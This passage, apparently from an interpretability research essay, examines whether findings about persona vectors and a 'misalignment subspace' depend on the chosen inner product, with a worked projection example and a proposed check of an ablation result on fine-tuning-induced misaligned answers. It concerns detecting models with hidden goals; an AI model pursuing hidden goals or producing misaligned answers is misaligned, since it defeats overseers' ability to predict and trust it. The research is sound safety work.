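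Choosing an inner product to suit a purpose helps least when the question is whether a model has a hidden goal. Answering that question requires predicting what the model will do in untested situations. A model with such a goal would find new means to the same end when circumstances change. The evidence for persona vectors, the assistant axis and the misalignment subspace consists mostly of judges' scores for the text of answers. A direction could control the tone or content of those answers without representing anything the model pursues over a longer task. Choosing a better inner product M would not supply the missing evidence about what the model does.

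### Checking whether the choice matters

If every reasonable inner product leads to the same conclusion, it doesn't matter which one we use, just as it doesn't matter whether we compare two distances in metres or in feet. For example, the eraser in *LEACE* makes the smallest possible change under every inner product. Conclusions about a value direction rarely hold across all reasonable inner products.

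Return to the state (2, 1) and the honesty direction (1, 0), and let M have rows (1, m) and (m, c), with c greater than m² so that M is positive definite. Removing the direction leaves

(2, 1) − (2 + m)(1, 0) = (−m, 1)

Because m can take any value, so can the first coordinate after the removal. If the later layers measure honesty with the probe (1, 0), the removal can bring the reading to zero, leave it unchanged or increase it. A conclusion about the model's conduct is therefore unlikely to hold under every possible inner product.

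We can still check whether a few well-motivated inner products give the same result. The identity matrix is a candidate in the residual stream because of the normalisation layers. Other candidates are the inverse covariance of the states and the Fisher metric, averaged over ordinary text. This shortlist is also a choice, but it assumes much less than picking a single M, and anyone who objects can add another candidate and repeat the test.

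For Nadaf's misalignment subspace, one would repeat the fine-tuning with the subspace projected out under each of the three inner products. If the rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero under all three, we could conclude with more confidence that misalignment needs this subspace to form. If the rates differed widely, the original result would hold for one way of removing the subspace, and the subspace's role would remain unclear. Nadaf did check one alternative explanation. The subspace overlaps with the assistant direction, with a mean cosine of 0.565, so the projection might have worked by disturbing the model's character as an assistant. Removing this overlap first still gave 0.0% misaligned answers, but that check also used the ordinary inner product.
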